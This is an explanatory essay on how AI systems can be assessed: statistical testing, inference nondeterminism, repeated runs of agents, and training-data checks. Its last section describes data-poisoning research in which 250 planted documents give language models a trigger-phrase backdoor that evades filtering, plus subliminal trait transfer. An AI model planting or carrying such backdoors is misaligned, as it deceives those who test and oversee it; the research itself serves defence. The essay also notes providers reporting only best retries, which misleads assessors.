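Fatal road accidents are rare, but common enough that the necessary testing is conceivable. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains this result for engineers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. Some comparisons would need hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars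 went on sale.

At the time, the most any developer had driven was about 1.3 million miles, as Paddock told Automotive Fleet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the RAND figure. At the old human rate, one would expect about three deaths over that distance, so even a record without any would fall just short of 95% confidence. The mileage alone does not show whether there were any deaths. The software also changed over those years, so the miles do not all belong to one frozen model.

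The evidence is strong for more frequent events. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human benchmarks, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had roughly 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference too large to be due to chance. The result holds for the urban roads where the cars drive, which the company has mapped beforehand, as Quartz (2026) notes.

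Kalra and Paddock were right about the order of events. The cars accumulated the miles by carrying passengers after the authorities had allowed them on the road, so those miles could not have informed that decision.

### Testing as the core of assessment

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that statistical testing should be the mandatory core of every conformity assessment. They wrote from a software research centre, a university and the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, in response to the draft of the EU AI Act. In their view, a procedure that creates trust in poorly tested systems is "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". They accept that nobody can predict the result of training a large model, and that an input on which it fails may lie among several on which it works. Some researchers conclude from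 this unpredictability that assessors should rely less on tests. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms conclude that assessors must measure how a model behaves because analysis cannot predict it, much as randomised trials establish whether a drug works.

Their illustration is a vegetable knife that someone has "trained" on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. In use, it does not cut one variety of apple, and it mostly fails outside the kitchen. Knowing that the knife is intended for cutting vegetables does not help the buyer much. It would be more useful to know how often it fails when someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe, and that rate could differ in a restaurant or in a household in China.

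To answer such a question, an assessor needs three things. The first is an application domain that can be sampled. Nobody can write down a probability distribution over all photographs of fruit, so Nessler and colleagues ask for a description in words of how to collect one random example at a time. For the fruit recogniser, it might read, "Choose one of the chain's Austrian shops at random, choose a random minute of its opening hours, and photograph the next fruit that a customer puts on the scale, using the specified camera model." The description must be clear enough that informed engineers who did not build the system would understand it the same way.

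Measured accuracy depends heavily on how the description weights different cases. If 80% of the fruit sold is apples and the rest is pears, a recogniser that labels everything an apple is 80% accurate on a random sample of sales. On a sample with equal numbers of both, a recogniser with 80% accuracy must identify at least 60% of the pears correctly. Both figures are valid, but readers need to know how the laboratory sampled to interpret either one.

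The assessor also needs minimum performance requirements, which Nessler and colleagues want to derive from a risk analysis. In conventional risk management, engineers usually take the probability of a failure as given and work out its consequences. Here they should start from the consequences and decide what probability is acceptable, and that probability becomes the requirement for the model. A shop where the cashier can correct a wrong label might accept one error in 200. An app that helps amateurs identify mushrooms needs a much stricter limit, separate from its overall accuracy, on how often it labels poisonous mushrooms edible.

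Finally, the assessor tests the trained model on independent random samples from the domain. No information about the samples may reach the training process, whether through similar training data or what the engineers know. The sample also has to be large enough to support the claim. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the model gets 94% of the test cases right. With 100 cases, a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would score at least 94% about 12% of the time, so the evidence is too weak at the usual 5% level. With 200 cases, that chance falls to about 3%, and the model passes.

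Nessler and colleagues also value human oversight, logging and protection against attacks, but rank them below the measured quality of the model. They consider rules about the composition of the training data futile or even harmful.

### Why not keep one good test set?

Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy to test every fruit recogniser on the same collection of labelled photographs, however good, even though this would save a standards body a lot of effort. Researchers do use fixed public test sets, known as benchmarks, but they use them to compare training methods under equal conditions, whereas a certificate concerns one particular model in real use. Once a certificate has commercial value, developers have a reason to tune their models to the test set, and nobody can rule out that information about the set has leaked into training. Nessler and colleagues therefore want laboratories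 to draw the samples after the developer has finished training.

A laboratory that tests scales can use the same reference weights for decades, even though every manufacturer knows what they weigh, because the mechanism that makes a scale read correctly at 5 kg also works at 4.9 kg. A model, however, can get 3,000 known photographs right by memorising them, which does not help it get a new one right.

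Leakage can happen by accident. In 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues built a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. They first split the images at random, so images of the same patient ended up in both the training and test sets, and the model could score well by recognising patients. Performance was lower when they later kept all of each patient's images in the same set.

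The objection is strongest against published test sets. A secret set can be reused to some extent. Suppose a laboratory reveals only whether a model passed, and a developer submits up to *k* models, changing each one after a rejection. As long as nothing else leaks, the developer's choices depend only on the number of rejections, so at most *k* different models are ever tested. The chance that any bad model passes without a failure is at most *k*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 submissions and a limit of one in 1,000, about 7,600 secret photographs keep that chance below 5%, compared with 2,995 for a single submission. This bound no longer holds if the laboratory returns the photographs on which the model failed. A secret set also becomes less representative over time, as shops change their lighting and stock new varieties.

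Repeated attempts remain a problem even when each test uses a fresh sample. If a developer submits 20 models that are all exactly at the limit, each to a new test with a 5% error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An assessor therefore needs to know how many attempts came before the successful one.

### Rare failures, attackers and chatbots

The method works best for a narrow task with inputs from the physical world, errors that people can recognise, and a tolerable failure rate of perhaps one in 100 or one in 1,000. The fruit recogniser and many industrial inspection systems fit this description.

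Rare failures are harder to rule out. If 1% of photographs show the yellow light of evening markets, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. If the recogniser labels all 30 correctly, the laboratory can only claim that it fails on less than about 10% of evening photographs. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to sample critical situations more heavily and adjust the calculation, so the laboratory could collect 3,000 evening photographs instead. This works if somebody has thought of evening light. For a dangerous condition that nobody has thought of, the laboratory has to rely on the overall random sample, which may contain no examples of it.

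Severe harms make this worse, because the risk analysis then requires a very low failure probability. Nessler and colleagues accept that many applications will need a large number of samples and call the effort "inevitable". They permit some synthetic data if strong mathematical arguments support its use. But if the required failure probability is near one in a billion, collecting enough samples is impossible. Their method would then correctly show that the evidence is insufficient, and someone would still have to decide whether to use the system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes the same tension in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, which highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

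Nessler and colleagues concede that random sampling cannot measure the risk from adversarial examples, because attackers choose their inputs. They recommend conventional security measures to keep attackers away from the model, but at a public shop counter this is only partly possible.

General-purpose assistants are the hardest case for the method because they have no natural application domain. A medical model receives measurements from a patient, but chatbot users can type anything. Nessler and colleagues think a laboratory could still test the answers to typical first prompts, for example for factual accuracy, and certify the assistant for that restricted use. They do not think this extends to whole conversations. A user who dislikes an answer rephrases the question, which is in effect a search for a particular output and resembles an attack even when the user means well. They consider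 the result of such a search nearly impossible to predict.

Testing only first prompts leaves out much of what people do with an assistant. A provider could instead sample complete conversations from its records, and the resulting error rate would be meaningful for the period it covers. But those users were responding to an earlier model's answers. They would have replied differently to a new model's answers, so replaying the old prompts would not show how the new model behaves in use. The laboratory would need people, or programs imitating people, to hold new conversations, and the result would depend on how closely they resembled real users.

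### The audit catalogue

A catalogue of audit requirements from the same Austrian group applies this position in practice. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, which covered only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and applications where errors do little harm. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems* (2023) repeated the three elements almost word for word. It called for statistical evaluation to be the "indispensable and binding core" of assessment and rejected document-only reviews of risky applications.

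The catalogue has since become more specific about the application domain, whose definition must now cover how the data arise, the technical conditions for recording them, and the sampling procedure, so that a third party can repeat the evaluation. Where the wording remains ambiguous, auditors refer to what an "average informed user" would understand, an idea borrowed from product liability law. This is a sensible way to settle disputes, but it means the statistics depend on a definition that is partly a matter of interpretation.

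In other respects the catalogue is closer to the opposing view than the position paper suggests. Its 13 groups of functional requirements include statistical tests, but also documentation of data sources, analysis of the training data, a reproducible training process, reasons for design decisions, and monitoring in use. For attacks, the auditors require an analysis of how someone might manipulate the inputs, followed by trials with current attack methods. Some of these checks can reveal flaws in the test itself. Auditors have found two problems that an examiner who saw only the test score could have missed: images from one video sequence in both the training and the test data, and systems meant for all of Europe but trained and tested only on data from German-speaking countries.

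TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells these audits, also dismisses the fear that thorough testing would cost too much, saying that even audits of complex models have been economically justifiable. It mentions projects in industry, driver assistance and medical diagnosis, but gives no sample sizes, failure limits or costs. The zero-failure formula requires about 3,000 labelled cases for a failure limit of one in 1,000 and about 3 million for a limit of one in a million, so the claim could be true only of audits against the looser limit. Outsiders had limited means of checking it, since the full catalogue was not public when *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reviewed it, and other auditors could not apply it.

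## What does randomness do to a test result?

A frozen network is deterministic in principle, because it no longer learns and puts an input through the same calculation every time. Articles on testing still often describe machine learning as non-deterministic by nature. Marijan and Gotlieb, for example, attribute differences between consecutive runs on the same input to "non-determinism intrinsic to ML", and they also call systems that keep learning non-deterministic.

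Part of the confusion comes from models that output probabilities. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) lists non-deterministic systems separately from probabilistic ones, whose behaviour people describe using probabilities. A fruit recogniser that returns "apple 80%, pear 20%" for a photograph can return the same figures every time. If its results vary, the randomness must come from something other than its use of probabilities, and the remedy depends on the source.

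### Where the variation comes from

Training usually involves a lot of randomness. The developer starts from random parameters and shuffles the photographs, using a random-number generator that begins from a number called the seed. A different seed produces a different model. This randomness causes variation between models, and it stops when training ends.

Developers deliberately build randomness into chatbots. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same output every time.

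Even with random sampling turned off, a model often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round after every addition and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, the results were identical to the last bit. This counts against the common assumption that the order varies because the parallel parts of a GPU finish at unpredictable times.

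The lab found that batching is the main cause of the variation. A server handles several users' requests together, and its software groups the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The server would return the same answers if it were given exactly the same set of requests, but a single user sees variation because the batch size depends on what everyone else is doing. Such a system is therefore deterministic only if other people's requests count as part of its input.

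To measure the effect, the lab gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

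The fix makes the software slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, another program for running language models.

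Hardware can also change a test result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, which are common because they save memory, one small model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was only about one point even with 16-bit numbers.

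Tiny rounding differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The two answers diverged from that word on. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of the computation, and got bit-identical results from those layers on three generations of GPU.

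Cooper and colleagues also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard template inserts the current date into its instructions. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the answers to up to 37.6% of the prompts diverged when they would otherwise have matched. The divergence came from an unintended change in the input rather than from randomness in the model.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, are especially exposed to changes around them. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the agents' computer desktop. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three of its runs fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5 showed a smaller drop that could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5 showed almost none.

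### Same recipe, different model

Because training involves randomness, the same procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but may behave differently elsewhere. Repeated runs of one finished model cannot reveal this. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

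Researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and code, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy was 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's score on the standard test poorly predicted its score on the pixelated images. Even on ordinary images, where the models' scores were nearly equal, any two models gave different labels to 16% of the images on average.

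D'Amour and colleagues also found the effect in medical models. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random start of the final training stage. Performance varied more between models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain the difference. Ten models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between models within some skin types, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four types examined, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

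One certificate can cover a whole series of shop scales, but a training recipe does not fix a model's behaviour closely enough for one certificate to cover every model trained from it. Repeating the training with a new seed produces a new model, and the old test results do not carry over to it. Copies of the finished parameters, however, are exact. A certificate should therefore identify one particular set of parameters, for instance by a checksum. Given what Yuan and colleagues found, it should also name the number format and the hardware.

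These experiments count equally against relying on the standard test and against relying only on an inspection of the recipe, since an inspector would have found the same data and code behind all 50 classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour the application requires. If the fruit recogniser has to work with a cheap, blurry camera, the laboratory should test the finished model on photographs from that camera.

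### What repeated runs can show

Suppose a shop's online assistant handles one particular refund request wrongly in 5% of runs. A tester who tries it once will see the right result 95% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which first reaches 95% at *n* = 59. This is the zero-failure formula again, with repeated runs in place of different photographs. Rarer variants take longer to find. The wording "New York City" appeared in 8 of 1,000 answers about Feynman, so a tester would need 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

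The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions of actual use. If the variation comes from batching, 59 runs on an idle server may all have the same batch size and give the same answer, in which case they would provide little more evidence than a single run.

If the requirement limits the overall failure rate, however, a laboratory does not have to run every test case 59 times. It can draw a new case each time and run it once. The failure probability is then an average over cases and runs, and the zero-failure formula holds exactly as it does for a deterministic model.

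A laboratory that runs each case only once cannot tell how the failures are distributed. An overall failure rate of 5% could mean that every request fails one time in twenty, or that one request in twenty always fails. Customers would experience these very differently, and the laboratory has to run the same cases repeatedly to tell them apart.

### Dividing a test budget

Suppose a laboratory tests *M* randomly chosen inputs, runs each one *N* times, and reports the average success rate. Let ρ be the probability that the system succeeds on a given input. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of the average, which in slightly simpler notation is

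Var = τ²/*M* + *v*/(*MN*)

Here τ² is the variance of ρ between inputs, and *v* is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), the variance between runs on the same input. More runs reduce only the second term, while more inputs reduce both.

Counting repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks makes results look too precise. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

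If new inputs cost nothing extra, the best plan is to run as many different inputs as possible once each. Usually they do cost extra, because somebody has to write each task and work out the correct result. Let a new input cost *a* and each run cost *b*. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

*N* = √((*v*/τ²) · (*a*/*b*))

In the simulation, Milletarì and Kundu drew the success probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, so τ² is 1/12 and *v* is 1/6. If an input costs €50 and a run costs €1, the best number of runs per input is √(2 · 50) = 10. A budget of €6,000 then pays for 100 inputs with ten runs each, and the standard error is about 3.2 points. Either one run on each of 117 inputs or 100 runs on each of 40 inputs would cost about the same, but the standard error would be 4.6 points. The laboratory first needs a small pilot with at least two runs per input, because it cannot separate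 τ² from *v* with only one.

If a standard prescribes a fixed list of cases and the verdict concerns only those, variation between inputs does not add uncertainty, and the laboratory can make the result as precise as it likes by doing more runs. That precision does not apply to cases outside the list.

### How often agents succeed every time

Agents show how much an average success rate can hide. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a hotel booking. A simulated customer talks to the agent, the agent works with a copy of the company's databases, and a program checks whether it left the right records behind. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The results for four of them were:

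| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Tasks solved in some attempts | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, and a laboratory that ran each task once could hardly have told them apart. But Claude Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it solved on every attempt, and GPT-5.4 had fewer than half as many that it never solved. A company that can restrict an agent to tasks it handles well might prefer Claude Opus 5, while one that can check each result and try again might prefer GPT-5.4.

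If a system succeeds at a task 20 times out of 20, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence by the zero-failure formula.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found a similar gap for agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Some of this inconsistency came from the tests, because the instructions could have several reasonable readings and the scoring program accepted only some of them. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three of three runs rose from 45% to 58%. An assessor who sees inconsistent results should therefore check the test's specification before attributing them to the system.

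Randomness can also change the actions an agent takes and what a task costs, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in these from consistency of outcomes. An agent that reaches the right result through different actions each time is harder to audit for compliance with a company's rules.

A provider with many measures and repeated runs to choose from could pick the most flattering ones after seeing the results. For example, if a provider may retry a failed task twice and report only the best attempt, an agent that fails half the time has an 88% chance of appearing to succeed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and reporting the measures separately instead of combining them into one score.

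### Does forcing determinism help?

Deterministic systems are easier to assess because a tester can reproduce a failure on demand, and any difference between two versions' outputs on the same input must come from a change in the system. But a deterministic system is not necessarily correct more often.

An assistant might answer one question correctly in 95% of runs and another in 40%, giving the same wrong answer the rest of the time. If the provider made it always give its most common answer, it would always get the first question right and the second wrong, and its average would fall from 67.5% to 50%. If its success rate on the second question had been 60%, it would always get both right. Real language models choose one token at a time, so the effect of setting the temperature to zero is harder to predict.

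Removing a model's own randomness can raise or lower the share of tasks an agent solves in every run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this for three agents by setting the temperature to zero and using routines unaffected by batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18% for OpenCUA and from 15% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22% to 17% for an agent based on Qwen. Even without the models' own randomness, all three agents solved some tasks in only some of their runs.

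Some errors recur on every attempt even when testers do nothing to make the results repeatable. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested multi-stage data analysis with three attempts per task. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either all three times or never. Repeating such tasks adds nothing to what the first attempt showed.

Determinism also guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. Customers rarely repeat each other's wording, and an assistant that always answers one version of a question correctly may always fail on a paraphrase. The difference can be as small as the date in the template. A laboratory still needs a wide sample of inputs, and it should test the configuration that customers will use. If the provider runs the assistant with random sampling switched on, results at temperature zero come from a different system. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling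 with several runs and reported error bars for evaluators who have the resources, and 32-bit numbers for those who rely on a single run at temperature zero.

Repetition can reduce random errors. If a product runs the model three times and takes the majority answer, an input that fails in 5% of independent runs will produce a wrong majority less than 1% of the time. Voting doesn't correct an error that occurs on every run. For example, if a scale always registers a customer's apples as pears, weighing them again won't help. Once somebody has found such an error, a programmer may be able to write a rule that catches it.

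## What does examining the training data add?

When a frozen recogniser makes the same mistake on every run, the training data are an obvious place to look for the cause. They may contain no photographs of one pear variety, or somebody may have labelled a whole crate of pears as apples. Assessors examine the data hoping to find such problems before customers do. They also need the data to judge whether the developer's own test was fair.

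### Data in place of a specification

If a programmer writes a pricing rule, an assessor can compare the rule with a written requirement. For the fruit recogniser, the closest thing to a requirement is 8,000 photographs with labels. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to show that learned components are safe enough to use, write that such data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". They conclude that any assurance argument, meaning a structured case that a system is acceptable for a stated use, has to deal with the data explicitly. They want datasets to have four properties:

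- Relevant data match the intended use. Photographs of German road signs are not relevant for a car that will drive in Britain.
- Complete data cover the situations the system will meet, in suitable combinations. A collection in which every cow stands on grass is incomplete.
- Balanced data contain enough examples of each class and each kind of case.
- Accurate data have correct measurements and labels.

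The UK National Physical Laboratory's guide *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) likewise tells developers to test the data as well as the model. The simplest checks are automatic. A program can confirm that every field has the expected format and type, and that every value, such as the brightness of a point in a brain scan, lies in a plausible range. These checks are worth doing because the training program often still produces a model from faulty values, and nobody notices the inconsistency.

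### Origins and labels

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people have done to them since. Ashmore and colleagues advise developers who reuse an existing dataset to get it from a trustworthy source, through a channel that protects it from tampering. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns legal requirements into concrete checks, including whether the developer logs each transformation of the data and tracks dataset versions. It lists nine checks under privacy and data governance. Eight concern procedures, and the only one it classes as a test is whether the data are encrypted. A developer who documented the data carefully could pass all nine even if the labels were wrong.

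Labels can be checked directly, though. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in the test data of ten commonly used datasets. Their software compared each example's label with the predictions of a model that had not trained on that example. It used the disagreements to estimate how often people had confused each pair of classes, and flagged the most suspicious examples. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

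In ImageNet, the software flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, almost 6% of the total. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%, and the rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples the software passed.

If 6% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%, so no laboratory could use that set to verify a limit of one error in 1,000. Wrong labels can also make a worse model score higher than a better one. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the existing benchmarks, but that larger models reproduced the labelling mistakes more often than smaller ones. They calculated that, with corrected ImageNet labels, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50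 if originally mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent.

Wrong labels in the training data may do less damage than wrong labels in the test data. Northcutt and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that deep learning tolerates a fair number of wrong training labels. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore check the test labels first. Some examples have no clearly right label. Ashmore and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. In such cases, an assessor can at least check that everyone who labelled the data followed the same rule.

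### Copies and gaps

Photographs that appear in both the training and the test data make a model look better than it is. Suppose the recogniser gets a share *e* of new photographs wrong but has memorised its training photographs, and a share *d* of the test set consists of copies. The measured error rate is then

(1 − *d*) · *e*

A recogniser with a true error rate of 5% would appear to have one of 2% if 60% of the test photographs were copies of training photographs and it got all of those right. A program can find identical files by comparing checksums, and resized or recompressed copies by comparing simplified versions of the images. Two photographs of the same crate taken a minute apart are harder to catch because most of their pixels can differ. To find such pairs, the assessor needs to know when and where each photograph was taken.

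European standards bodies are writing a standard on data for the AI Act. Davenport, who convenes the working group, outlines the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). The draft includes a part on the "semantic independence" of test data, which suggests that test data will not count as independent just because it shares no identical files with the training data.

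Information can also leak through a single field. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of patient identifiers, which may have distinctive values for patients already diagnosed. A surprisingly strong correlation between a field and the label is a warning sign of such a leak.

An assessor can find gaps in the data by counting the photographs for each shop, season, fruit variety and kind of lighting, and by looking for large regions with no examples. Ashmore and colleagues also want the data to cover failures elsewhere in the system. They count a cracked camera lens as a failure, but treat a fly on the lens as part of normal operation.

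Counting is less useful for combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each can combine in 59,049 ways, so 8,000 photographs leave at least 86% of the combinations empty. Most of these gaps are probably harmless, but the counts do not show which. Ashmore and colleagues list measuring completeness as an open problem. They describe a similar difficulty with imbalance. It is easy to see that nearly all the people in a dataset are between 20 and 40, but much harder to work out how that affects the model.

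### When rare cases become common

The proportions in a test set matter even if it has no gaps. Suppose the recogniser mislabels 1% of photographs in ordinary light and 20% of those in the yellow light of evening markets. Evening photographs make up 5% of the test set, so the overall error rate is

0.95 · 1% + 0.05 · 20% = 1.95%

The manufacturer then sells the scale mainly to market traders, and evening light accounts for 30% of use:

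0.70 · 1% + 0.30 · 20% = 6.7%

The error rate has more than tripled, although the model is the same and performs as before in each kind of light. The cause is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

An assessor can anticipate the problem from the composition of the test set, but not from the 1.95% figure alone. If *r* is the share of evening photographs in use, the error rate is 1% + 19% · *r*. If the limit is 3%, the recogniser meets it only while *r* stays below about 10.5%, and a certificate could state that condition.

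The estimate of the error rate in evening light also has to be precise enough. A test set of 3,000 photographs contains 150 evening ones, and with 30 errors among them, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is roughly 14% to 26%. The error rate at the markets could therefore be from about 5% to 9%. The laboratory needs more evening photographs to narrow that range, because more photographs in ordinary light would hardly help.

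This calculation works only for recorded differences. The assessor cannot separate the two error rates if nobody noted the lighting, and has no 20% figure to put into the formula if the test set contains no evening photographs.

### Cues that work in one hospital

A model can also learn a spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose one hospital sends mostly X-rays of patients with pneumonia, and another mostly X-rays of healthy people. A model can then do well by recognising the hospital, perhaps from a marking at the edge of the image.

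During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee report that their models performed well on new X-rays from the same source as the training data, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models trained on a dataset from a single region, which the researchers had expected to contain fewer spurious cues, had the same problem.

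A standard test misses this because its X-rays usually come from the same sources as the training data, as *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* points out. The remedy is to test at hospitals that contributed no training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this before the pandemic in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems.

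So an outcome test can expose a spurious cue if its application domain includes other hospitals. Inspecting the data can help earlier, because a simple table of diagnoses by hospital would show that the two are correlated. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report such details about patients, hospitals and image processing so that experts can predict where a model may go wrong.

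But inspectors can miss cues even when they are looking for them. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, researchers removed the cues they knew about. They avoided artefacts from low-resolution images and large age differences between the groups, and cropped the images to the lungs. The models still learned to tell the sources apart, and the researchers could only guess how. One possibility was that a hospital had used a particular X-ray machine only in its COVID ward, and the machine left a recognisable trace in the images.

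### Planted samples

An attacker may also tamper with the data on purpose, which is called data poisoning. The attacker can use false labels to make the model worse overall, or plant examples that create a backdoor, which ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much planted text this takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent.

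Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer. In this experiment, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the same 250 documents still worked. They made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

The experiment taught models a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and the biggest commercial models are larger than the 13 billion parameters it covered. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

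Finding 250 planted documents by reading the training data would be impractical. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the others were about as long, the largest models' training data contained about 155 million documents. An inspector picking documents at random would have to read about 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one planted document. At a minute per document, that would take 31,000 hours.

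Software reads faster than people and could easily spot gibberish, but it can miss subtler samples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text and reports that most configurations found none of the planted examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive data filtering even when the defender knows how the attack works.

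A dataset can even pass on a trait that appears nowhere in its text. In experiments on "subliminal learning", summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told one language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although someone inspecting the dataset would have seen only numbers. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of adapting a trained model that uses less computation, so other training methods may not produce it.

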